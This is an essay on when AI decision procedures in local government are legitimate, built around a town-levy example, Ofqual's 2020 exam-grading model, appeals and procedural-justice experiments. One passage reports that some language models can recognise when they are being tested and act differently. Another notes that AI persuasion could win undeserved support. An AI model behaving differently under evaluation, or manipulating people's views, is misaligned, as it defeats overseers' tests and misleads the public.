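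But human deciders are opaque too. Chomanski contrasts an ideal queen, who weighs the evidence in a trial and accurately explains her reasons, with a more realistic one whose judgment also responds to things unrelated to the evidence. He argues that governments have good reasons to use algorithms to support their decisions, despite the threat to legitimacy. The town voted by secret ballot, and nobody can say exactly why 1,200 people voted yes. Juries normally deliberate in private and give no reasons for their verdicts. If legitimacy required people to understand how each verdict was reached, votes and jury trials would not be legitimate either. Danaher's first premise is more plausible if it requires people to understand the procedure, including why it tends to produce good verdicts.

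*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* takes the criticism further, arguing that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. For example, an official who hides her reasons may be hiding a bribe. Software has no such duties in the relevant sense, the paper says, so the standards people apply to human rulers do not carry over to algorithms. That may be true of the software, but the council that installs it still has duties to the public.

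### Explaining a system and explaining an output

A resident who gets a bill for $700 may want to know why the town charges this amount, or why it lets an AI system set charges at all. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that governments should concentrate on the second question. Pamuk first examines *counterfactual explanations*, which state what would have to change for a person to get a different result. The resident might learn that her charge would have been $200 lower if she had taken in a lodger.

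This helps her to plan, but she cannot learn from it whether the charge is just or the system reliable, and she has to take the advice on trust. Pamuk thinks it also gives the state more power over her, and imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as moving house or getting treatment. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them.

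Pamuk criticises the alternative of full technical transparency. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to disclose such things as a model's architecture and parameters. Most citizens cannot use that information, so Pamuk expects disclosure to empower experts from private companies, who would interpret it for everyone else without being accountable to them. She wants a *system-level justification* instead, which would explain in ordinary language how the whole system distributes benefits and burdens, and defend that distribution by standards that people have settled politically.

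This is the kind of justification Estlund requires. Christiano would also make it public, because people should be able to see that others treat them as equals, as well as be treated that way. If the council published what households at each income level pay, a resident could check whether the system charged her more than others like her.

The resident with the $700 bill needs something more specific if she suspects a mistake in her own case, because the system may have good rules but the wrong floor area for her house. An explanation of one output is useful only if it is accurate, and a language model can write a persuasive defence of a figure it reached in some other way. The town would do better to give her the data about her household and let her correct it.

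### How people could know that the system is reliable

Anyone can see that the jurors in Prejuria will do better than chance, even without knowing what they say to one another. The trial is public, the evidence is of a familiar kind, and everyone has some experience of how ordinary people judge such evidence. Nobody has comparable experience of how a large AI model decides on a tax, so its users have to judge its reliability by its results.

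An AI decision procedure can sometimes be acceptable to all qualified views. A town that uses an AI system to predict how much money a levy will raise will find out within a year whether the prediction was right. But to check the system's judgment that a levy is just, the town would already have to know which levies are just, and the residents disagree about that.

Suppose the council tests the system on 100 past proposals, asking whether each was just. Some residents think that taxes should follow income, and others think that they should follow what each household gets from the town. Each group marks the answers by its own standard:

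| | Proposals where the standards agree | Proposals where they disagree | All proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of proposals** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **System right by the income standard** | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| **System right by the benefit standard** | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Random answers would score about 50 by either standard, so one group will say the system does much better than chance and the other will say it does worse. Both can accept that it was right on 30 of the 40 proposals where the standards agree, but this is weak evidence about the other 60, the ones the town needs help with.

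*Authority and Expertise* gives a general reason to be wary here. It argues that an expert's authority is justified only if it makes up for some shortcoming in the people who obey, and only if the policy of obeying does not leave them with problems much like those it was meant to solve. Residents who are poor judges of taxes may have good reason to defer to a better judge. But deferring to a system does not help them if they need the same judgment to tell whether it is better.

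An overall score can also hide how unevenly the mistakes are distributed. Suppose the system sets the right charge for 950 of 1,000 households, and all 50 mistakes affect the 100 households with expensive houses and small incomes. Those 100 could accept that the system is 95 per cent accurate and still have a reasonable objection, because it is right for only half of them.

Another difficulty is that a test score is evidence about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Engineers had to write that behaviour into the cars, but developers and outside researchers have found that some recent language models can often recognise when they are being tested, and that this can affect what they do without anyone having intended it.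 A qualified resident who knows this can accept that the system passed the council's tests and still doubt that it will behave the same way when it sets the levy.

The vote's results can't be checked against known right answers either, and Estlund defends it partly on the ground that many people think together. The council could similarly say that the system reads all the evidence, never tires and owns no house in the town. These are advantages, but they don't show that the system weighs the evidence correctly. If the same system sets taxes in fifty towns, it may also make the same mistake in all of them.

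### Whether the system places anyone above the rest

Giving graduates extra votes would rank some residents below others. An AI system that set everyone's taxes might seem to avoid this problem, because no resident would have more say than another. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to rule by the wise do not apply to rule by AI. The objection "why them and not me?" has little force against a machine that is unlike any resident.

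She can ask it about the people who build the machine. Suppose the system scores each possible levy as its total benefit to pupils minus the hardship to homeowners, with a weight on hardship. The figures are invented, and the last three columns give each levy's score under different weights.

| Levy | Benefit | Hardship | Weight ½ | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$300** | 50 | 10 | 45 | 40 | **30** |
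| **$500** | 80 | 30 | 65 | **50** | 20 |
| **$700** | 100 | 60 | **70** | 40 | −20 |

Whoever chooses the weight chooses the levy. If an engineer at the company that supplies the system sets it at a half, the town pays $700, and if she sets it at two, the town pays $300. If the residents voted on the weight instead, she would have no special say over it. But a vote works only if the weight is a number that someone can look up. In a large language model, the balance between pupils and homeowners results from the training as a whole. Perhaps nobody knows what that balance is, but the supplier's choices still affect it.

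Danaher considers the reply that the designers are then the real rulers. He answers that a system can develop beyond what even its designers understand, and that if it doesn't, the town has replaced rule by algorithm with rule by a few experts. Pamuk's criticism of technical transparency points to another privileged group, the specialists who would tell everyone else what the system was doing.

A special position is not always objectionable, since councillors have one too. But the residents elect their councillors and know who they are, while a supplier may be based in another country and keep its methods secret. The town could reduce this difference by choosing the supplier openly, requiring it to record every change, and giving the residents a way to dismiss it.

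Donahue objects that rule by the wise, including rule by AI, would deny a people the opportunity for collective moral achievement, even if nobody controlled the system unfairly. If the residents argue for two months and then choose a just tax, they have done something good together, but they haven't if they merely pay the tax a system sets. The 800 might answer that the town used its opportunity to choose an unjust tax. People can also reasonably disagree about how much such achievements matter compared with the harm to households that pay too much. Still, a qualified resident who values such achievements has a reason to deny that the system is as good as the vote, however accurate the system is.

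### What the residents would have accepted

People could often find out what a software procedure will decide before they agree to it. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, the council could feed it forecasts for the next ten years and print the charges for every household. A resident who read the printout before agreeing would be doing something close to accepting a list of verdicts. The printout would remove much of the uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock think makes it possible to agree on a rule.

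Estlund's requirement doesn't depend on uncertainty. A resident could read that her charge would be too high in four of the ten years and still accept that no other procedure was clearly better. But the printout changes which mistakes she should have to tolerate. A community has to tolerate its juries' mistakes partly because nobody can remove them in advance. Suppose the printout lists the system's next 100 decisions, and all qualified residents agree that 5 are mistaken. The town could correct those 5 before anyone pays, so it would have no excuse for enforcing them. The argument for accepting mistakes would then cover only decisions that people disagree about.

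The charges will depend on incomes and building costs that nobody knows yet, so the printout will be partly wrong. Private access to the system is more worrying. An owner who could query it might find out which alterations to her house would lower her charge. The council could try ten wordings of its question on a language model, then officially submit the one that gave the answer it wanted. To accept a procedure, the residents would have to agree on the inputs and the wording as well as the software.

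The software will also change. Suppose the supplier retrains the system, and the new version corrects 25 of 1,000 charges and makes 5 new mistakes. The number of correct charges rises from 900 to 920, but 5 households that used to get the right bill now get the wrong one, and they can fairly ask whether anyone agreed to the change.

Whether the residents' acceptance extends to a new version of the AI depends on what they accepted. If they accepted one particular version, the council has to justify the new one from the beginning. If they accepted whatever version the supplier currently offers, the procedure has not changed, but they have given the supplier the power to alter the town's taxes, and a qualified resident could refuse that. If they accepted any version that passes a test set by the town, the procedure is more like the jury system, where the jurors change from trial to trial but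 the rules for choosing and instructing them stay the same. This is the best option if the town has a good test, which is easier to devise for forecasts than for justice.

Repeated retraining could also affect the standard people use to judge the system. Pamuk notes that when people follow an algorithm's advice, they make its predictions more accurate and the system harder to reform. Hart's players could tell when their scorer had stopped following the rule because they still knew the rule. If the supplier trained each version on the previous version's charges, and the residents came to call a charge fair because the system had set it, they could no longer tell whether the system had departed from the original standard.

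### The best case for accepting an AI decision procedure

The council would have a much better case if residents went on voting on the rate of the levy and on who is exempt, and the AI system only estimated what each house is worth. The town already needs someone to do this, and its human assessor makes mistakes. Residents who disagree about which taxes are just can agree that a good estimate is close to what a buyer would pay.

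Residents can also check the system's estimates. Suppose that 60 of the town's houses sell during the year, and that the system's estimates, made before the sales, miss the prices by $15,000 on average, while the assessor's miss by $30,000. Nobody knew which houses would sell, so the system could not have treated them differently to do well on a test. Any resident can look up the prices and compare them with the estimates, without knowing anything about machine learning. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government presuppose that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable cognitive abilities. With house prices, a gap in ability matters less, because people who could not have made an estimate can still see that it was wrong.

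The council could then argue as follows:

- The residents voted for this arrangement after open debate. It lapses after three years unless they renew it, and they can end it sooner.
- The system's estimates are closer to sale prices than the assessor's are, for cheap houses as well as expensive ones.
- A town may collect a tax on estimates made in this way unless the result is gravely unjust.
- The bills are not gravely unjust.

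A resident can accept all of this and still insist that the system has overvalued her house by $40,000. If the levy is 1 per cent of a house's value, that would mean she pays $400 a year too much. She can accept that the bill is binding without accepting that it is correct, just as she could if the assessor had made a mistake.

A narrow remit also reduces the other difficulties. The supplier still makes choices that nobody else sees, but if those choices favour owners of expensive houses, the sale prices will show it. The town can keep using an old version while it compares a new one's estimates with a year of later sales. If the system's estimates get worse, the residents have evidence that everyone can accept, and they don't need the supplier's permission to stop using it.

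In a similar case from medicine, a doctor relies on software to decide which patients to refer to a specialist. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, discuss Holm's argument that accuracy and fairness can fully account for the legitimacy of such a procedure. They object that judging procedures by their results leaves out how people treat one another. On their view, developers should listen to the people a system affects as a way of relating to them as equals, even if listening does not improve the results. The town could meet much of this objection by inviting residents to help design the arrangement and letting an official hear their complaints. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient within government agencies. It cites a 2024 memorandum that required American federal agencies to provide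 notice, human consideration and remedies when their use of AI affected people's rights.

The vote for the arrangement answers Estlund's question about who is boss. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that an AI system's legitimacy is borrowed from the people and institutions that design it, deploy it and rely on it. The paper treats this as a weakness, since people outside the system must supply any remedy when it goes wrong. For a narrow task it is also an advantage, because nobody has to claim that the system is entitled to rule. The residents still rule, and the system works for them as the assessor did.

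There are still reasons to object. The system may be worst at valuing houses that seldom come up for sale, and a few dozen sales a year provide little evidence for comparing rich and poor neighbourhoods. The assessor may leave, and after ten years nobody in the town may know how to value a house without the system. Residents could still vote to end the arrangement, but doing so would cost far more than at the start. Danaher warns that a community can keep deferring to experts after it has lost sight of its reasons for doing so. The town could guard against this by paying someone to value one house in twenty by hand every year. These doubts are about how well the arrangement works, and the town can address them with evidence and money.

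A supporter of the original proposal could reply that residents already elect councillors whose reasoning they cannot follow in detail. If their vote is good enough to set a levy, it seems good enough to choose a system that sets one, provided that they can take back the power later. This is a serious argument, and a vote to adopt the system would be better than having the council impose it. But the vote would justify the system's levies only if voters could tell, at least better than chance, which systems set just taxes. They have some basis for judging councillors, who argue with rivals in public, but to judge the system they would have test scores that depend on a disputed standard. A qualified resident could reject the claim that the system sets just taxes, even if she accepted that it estimates house prices more accurately.

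The residents could reduce the problem by settling more of the standard themselves. They might vote that the levy must raise $1 million, rise with income and take no more than 2 per cent of what any household earns. The system would then work out the charges, and anyone could check them against the rules. This would probably be acceptable to all qualified views if the vote is, because the voters would have decided everything that the residents disagree about. But the council would gain less from using the system, since most of the work would be arithmetic. A system that had to decide more about justice might be more useful, but it would be harder to show everyone that it decides well.

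The council could also have the system recommend a levy and let the residents vote on it. The vote would then justify the levy as before, and the system would be an adviser the residents could ignore. How much this differs from the original proposal depends on how they treat the recommendation. If they study it and sometimes reject it, they are still deciding the levy. But if they approve it every year without looking at it, the system in effect sets the levy, and the vote is no longer evidence that anyone in the town has thought about whether the levy is just.

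## Rejecting particular AI verdicts: appeal, withdrawal and public acceptance

Suppose the town adopts the narrower arrangement, in which the AI system only estimates house values, and one owner's estimate is so high that she pays $400 a year too much. She has good evidence of the mistake, because a nearly identical house next door has just sold. She could reject the estimate in five ways:

| | What the owner does | Can she still accept the procedure? |
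|---|---|---|
| **Disbelieve** | She thinks the estimate is wrong. | Yes |
| **Protest** | She says so in public and presses the council to change it. | Yes |
| **Appeal** | She asks an official to correct it, by the route the arrangement provides. | Yes, if she would also accept losing |
| **Refuse to comply** | She pays $400 less than the bill. | Only in exceptional cases |
| **Withdraw acceptance** | She stops regarding the system's estimates as binding. | No |

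She can also protest against the procedure while still accepting it. She might campaign to bring back the human assessor and keep paying her bills in the meantime, just as a supporter of proportional representation obeys laws passed by a parliament elected under another system. Withdrawing acceptance means holding that the town may not enforce any of the system's estimates, including those that are too low. If she rejects only the estimates that cost her money, she is objecting to those estimates, not to the procedure.

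A person can consistently accept a procedure and refuse to comply with one of its verdicts if no procedure could justify that verdict, or if a weightier duty overrides the duty to comply. A $400 overcharge normally meets neither condition.

One mistaken estimate is usually a poor reason to stop accepting a procedure, but it can be a good one if it reveals a flaw in how the procedure works. If the owner discovered that the system had raised her estimate because of her surname, that one case would discredit the procedure, since the same rule would affect everybody else's estimates.

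### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the British government cancelled school exams in England, including the A-levels that students take at about 18 and universities use to choose applicants. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had advised holding the exams with social distancing or, failing that, delaying them. Its third option was calculated grades, which the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, chose. Teachers gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject, and a statistical model adjusted the grades, partly to fit the school's results in earlier years. The model was much simpler than today's AI systems, but its output determined most grades unless an appeal changed them.

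Many people supported the plan at first. In May, Ofqual (2020) announced that 82 per cent of the 12,623 people who answered its consultation agreed with adopting the grading process. Ofqual's fuller analysis, *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020), shows that the figure covers only the 11,024 who answered one question, about collecting teachers' grades and rankings. On the statistical model, 89 per cent agreed with its aims, but only 54 per cent thought that emphasising schools' past results was likely to be the fairest method, and a third disagreed. Ofqual warned that the respondents were not necessarily representative.

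Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The education magazine Tes (2020) reported that the model had lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' grades and raised about 2.3 per cent. According to Robert Halfon, who chaired the House of Commons Education Committee, Ofqual published the details of the model only on results day, although the committee had asked for them in July. Students protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual dropped the model. In the announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, Williamson conceded that there was more unfairness than an appeals process could reasonably resolve. Students received their teachers' grades, or the model's grades where those were higher.

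The students had not agreed to any of this, and few could contest a result. Schools could appeal if they had submitted the wrong data or if an exam board had made a mistake. A student with evidence of bias could complain, but could not appeal on the ground that her teacher had misjudged her. Ofqual reasoned that nobody was better placed than the teacher to judge what she would have achieved, and that moving her up the ranking would move somebody else down. A week before the results, it added examples of when schools might appeal, such as when they had an unusually able group. *A-Levels 2020* (2020), from the higher education think tank HEPI, argued for a broader right to appeal against unfair grades, which would restore teachers' judgments that an algorithm had overturned.

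On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals that relied on mock exams, and took them down the same day after Williamson objected. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, later told the Education Committee that this route looked likely to give 85 to 90 per cent of candidates their teachers' grades and leave out a small number who had no access to it (*The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). Appeals that overturn that many verdicts in effect replace the procedure.

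It is less clear that mistakes discredited the model. Another Ofqual official told the committee that the model's accuracy was very similar to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. Taylor said that the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would ever accept the scheme. Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair* quotes his view that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results significantly more acceptable.

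Taylor gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year about 200 of them would do badly in the exam and get a B, so a model that keeps overall results in line with past years must give about 200 of them a B. But if their chances are equal, nothing in their records shows which 200 to choose. About 160 of the 200 would have got an A in the exam, and about 160 of the 800 who receive an A would have missed it, so about 320 students have the wrong grade. Giving everyone an A would produce only about 200 wrong grades, all of them too high. Ofqual had reasons to care about the totals, since inflated grades would be unfair to students in other years. But a student who gets a B for the sake of the totals can reasonably object that her grade was not based on an assessment of her as an individual.

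Taylor thought the process felt unfair because students had no "agency", meaning that they could not do anything to affect their grades. Students can affect their grades in an exam, even if examiners make as many mistakes as the model. The results made this lack of agency obvious, which the consultation had not. Students who lost university places also had a strong interest in objecting, so the protests do not show how many would have rejected the model if it had given them the grades they wanted.

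### An arbitrator and a strike zone

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents. Both sides must agree to use it. The system drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing. American courts will normally set aside an arbitrator's award for reasons such as fraud or bias, but not just because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong.

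A builder who agrees to this and loses can think the award mistaken and complain about it, but he has promised to pay. His actual agreement gives him a reason to comply that the exam students did not have. If he decides that the system is unreliable, he can keep it out of his next contract, but he still has to pay this award. Arbitration is usually private, so outsiders may take a long time to learn whether the system's mistakes should discredit it. The builder's reason to comply does not apply to people who have no choice, such as the town's homeowners.

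From the 2026 season, Major League Baseball lets players appeal an umpire's ball or strike call to a camera system. A committee of owners, players and an umpire approved the rule in September 2025. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and they must do so immediately and without help from the dugout. The cameras then show whether the pitch crossed the strike zone. Each team starts the game with two challenges and keeps a challenge if it succeeds.

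Players won just over half of their challenges in a 2025 spring training trial. They challenge only the calls they doubt, so this does not mean that umpires get half their calls wrong. The system allows for umpires' mistakes, and a successful challenge corrects one call without discrediting the rest. A team that has used up its challenges must accept even an obviously wrong call.

The league had to give the machine a more exact standard. The traditional rule defined the strike zone by the batter's knees, shoulders and trousers, while the new system sets the top of the zone at 53.5 per cent of the batter's height and the bottom at 27 per cent. By agreeing on these numbers, the league made it possible to say when a call is wrong. Nobody can appeal against the machine, so its calls are final in the way that those of Hart's scorer are, but they can still be wrong if a camera measures badly.

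### What an appeal adds and costs

An appeal can bring in facts that a system has no way to consider. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, describes software that helped decide whether people with illnesses qualified for a carer. An assessor answered no to a question about whether one person had any foot problems, because the person was an amputee. A human reviewer would immediately see what was wrong.

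Appeals can also expose mistakes that affect many people. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, point out that courts save the most by using AI on a large scale, so its errors will affect many litigants. If the town's system overvalues every house with a flat roof, one owner's successful appeal should lead the town to check all the others. The textbook chapter mentions that British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years on evidence from flawed accounting software. Each postmaster had a reason to doubt the software, but a single complaint looked much weaker than all of them would have looked together.

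Metikoš and van Domselaar set out several reasons to let people contest decisions that judges make with the help of AI. In some theories, contestation is valuable because it corrects errors, and in others because it respects litigants as people who can reason and have a standing in society, whether or not the result changes. The second reason helps explain the anger over the exams, because a student who could argue her case would be heard even if her grade stayed the same.

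The legal scholar Richard Posner distinguished error costs, the harm that wrong decisions do, from direct costs, such as judges' time. He thought legal procedures should make the sum of the two as small as possible. On this view, a right to contest traffic fines might not be worth the money. Ronald Dworkin held instead that someone with the law on his side is entitled to win even if society loses overall. Neither view implies that every decision should stay open to appeal indefinitely, since even Dworkin's litigant needs a final judgment to benefit from winning.

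Appeals can increase the number of errors. Suppose the system values 1,000 houses, and gets 900 right, 50 too high and 50 too low. An official who hears each appeal afresh decides correctly 80 per cent of the time. If all 50 owners whose houses were valued too high appeal, he corrects 40 of those valuations. If 100 owners with correct valuations also appeal, he wrongly lowers 20 of theirs, and the total number of wrong valuations falls from 100 to 80. But if 300 owners with correct valuations appeal, he wrongly lowers 60, and the total rises to 120.

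Owners whose estimates are too low have no reason to appeal. In the first case, 70 of the 80 remaining mistakes are therefore underestimates, and the town collects less than the voters intended. England's decision to let students keep the higher of two grades similarly favoured high grades.

The town can avoid most of this by letting the official change an estimate only when the owner brings evidence, such as a recent sale next door or an error in the floor area. It would still have to decide how long she has to appeal and who hears the case. If she could reopen the estimate, and then the official's ruling, whenever she disagreed, neither would settle anything, and each owner would again pay what she thinks right. Appeals must therefore end somewhere, and people then have to accept some mistakes.

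The owner may also need an explanation before she can appeal. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the main purpose of the right to an explanation of automated decisions is to let people contest them. An explanation of her estimate would help her appeal more than an explanation of the whole system, which is more useful for arguing that the town should stop using it. An inaccurate explanation may lead her to base her appeal on a factor that hardly affected her bill.

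### Whether people accept fair procedures when they lose

The American psychologist Tom Tyler has been the most influential defender of the idea that people care a great deal about how officials reach decisions. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. He found that people's views of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought they had been treated fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. People who regarded these authorities as legitimate were also more likely to say that they obeyed the law. But these were surveys, and people who are pleased with a result may remember the process as fairer than it was.

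Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Persson and colleagues (2019) used vignette and field experiments to separate these effects in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. A vignette experiment gives people different versions of a short story and compares their answers. They confirmed that fair procedures make people more willing to accept decisions, but found that a favourable outcome had by far the strongest effect. They concluded that democratic governments can achieve little acceptance through the procedural means available to them. This suggests that a council can't rely on a fair vote to make the 800 content with a levy they oppose. It doesn't show whether the 800 ought to pay, since people may be unwilling to do their duty.

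Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment on taxes that he published with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale in 2024. Participants earned money through a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30 per cent of it in tax, which would go to one of ten organisations. By default, the experimenters chose the recipient at random, but participants could pay to have a say instead. The more influence they could have, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid the tax.

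Most participants also believed, correctly, that other people would choose recipients they themselves found acceptable, which weakens the apparent support for participation. Engel and his co-authors concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to send the money where they wanted. The inference is plausible, though they might also have valued having a say for its own sake. A harder test would be whether they would still pay for a vote they expected to lose.

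#### Decisions by algorithms

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 people in the United States about three kinds of public decision: where the police should search people for weapons, whom a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. They recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 63 per cent were men. Each participant read about all three decisions, with the same division of work between human and algorithm in each. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness and expected accuracy from 1 to 7, with these average results:

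| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **A human who always makes their own analysis as well as using an algorithm** | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| **A human alone** | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| **A human who usually relies on the algorithm** | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| **An algorithm alone** | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The differences are small. The largest, between the first and last rows, is about half a point on a seven-point scale. Its effect size *r* is 0.155, and researchers conventionally call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. Every average is above the midpoint of 4, so participants did not, on average, find any of the procedures very unfair. Participants still rated the algorithm alone lower after the researchers took expected accuracy into account, so doubts about its accuracy do not fully explain the lower rating.

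The third row is the most worrying for the town, because participants rated a human who usually follows the algorithm about as fair as a human who decides alone. A council could keep an official who approves nearly every estimate without checking it, and residents might consider the arrangement as fair as having an assessor who decides alone.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review other studies, which differ in their results. In some, people trust human judges more than algorithmic ones. In others, students rate an algorithm as fairer than a human admissions committee, and public employees prefer algorithms for simple tasks and humans for complex ones. Engel concludes that attitudes depend on the context and that better design can change them. He cites *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* (2026), in which Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach ran an experiment with more than 4,000 people. Giving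 reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, and reasons that addressed the individual case removed most of the difference in perceived fairness.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants judged the procedures without knowing any outcome, and their answers had no consequences. Their ratings are therefore a reasonable measure of what people think of a procedure in advance, but a poor guide to what those people would do after a decision went against them. Most people who answered Ofqual's consultation also supported the process in advance.

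### Being accepted and being acceptable

These experiments measure perceived legitimacy, which is how many people regard a decision or an authority as legitimate, and how strongly. They do not measure legitimacy in Estlund's sense, since some qualified people could have a conclusive objection even when the average rating is 5.20. A low rating doesn't prove that a procedure is unacceptable either, because the raters may have misunderstood how it works or hold views that do not count as qualified.

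Surveys can still be useful evidence. If many thoughtful people reject a procedure and give the same reason, the council should find out whether a qualified person could hold that reason. The third of respondents who disagreed with emphasising schools' past results gave Ofqual a warning of this kind. Some of them said that students would suffer for the poor performance of earlier pupils, the objection that mattered in August.

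Confusing the two kinds of legitimacy is dangerous because it may be easier to change people's attitudes than to improve the procedure. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, argue that governments can make AI decisions seem legitimate by giving reasons for them, without publishing the whole process. Their proposal is sensible if the reasons are the real ones. But a council could also give residents attractive reasons unrelated to how the system set their bills, and a survey might record the same increase in perceived fairness.

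AI systems could make this much easier. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Giving to charity is different from accepting a tax, so the result does not show that AI could reconcile the 800 to the levy. But it does suggest that a council with such a system could win more support for an arrangement than it deserves.

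Suppose the council uses AI to write to every household before the vote on automated estimates, telling retired owners that the new system will be cheaper and parents that it will bring in more money for the school. Engel notes that politicians can use such personalisation to hide part of their programme from the voters who would dislike it. If support rises from 45 to 60 per cent, the arrangement passes, but any good objection a resident had before the letters went out still stands.

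The letters also weaken the claim that the arrangement is justified because residents voted for it after open debate. If the same letters could have won support for a system that valued houses badly, the vote is little evidence that this one values them well. An AI system that instead showed residents the sale prices and helped them compare the estimates would make their votes better evidence, even if it changed as many minds. The council could make these two kinds of persuasion easier to tell apart by publishing every version of its letters and letting opponents use the same system. The retired owners and the parents could then read the letters sent to the other group.
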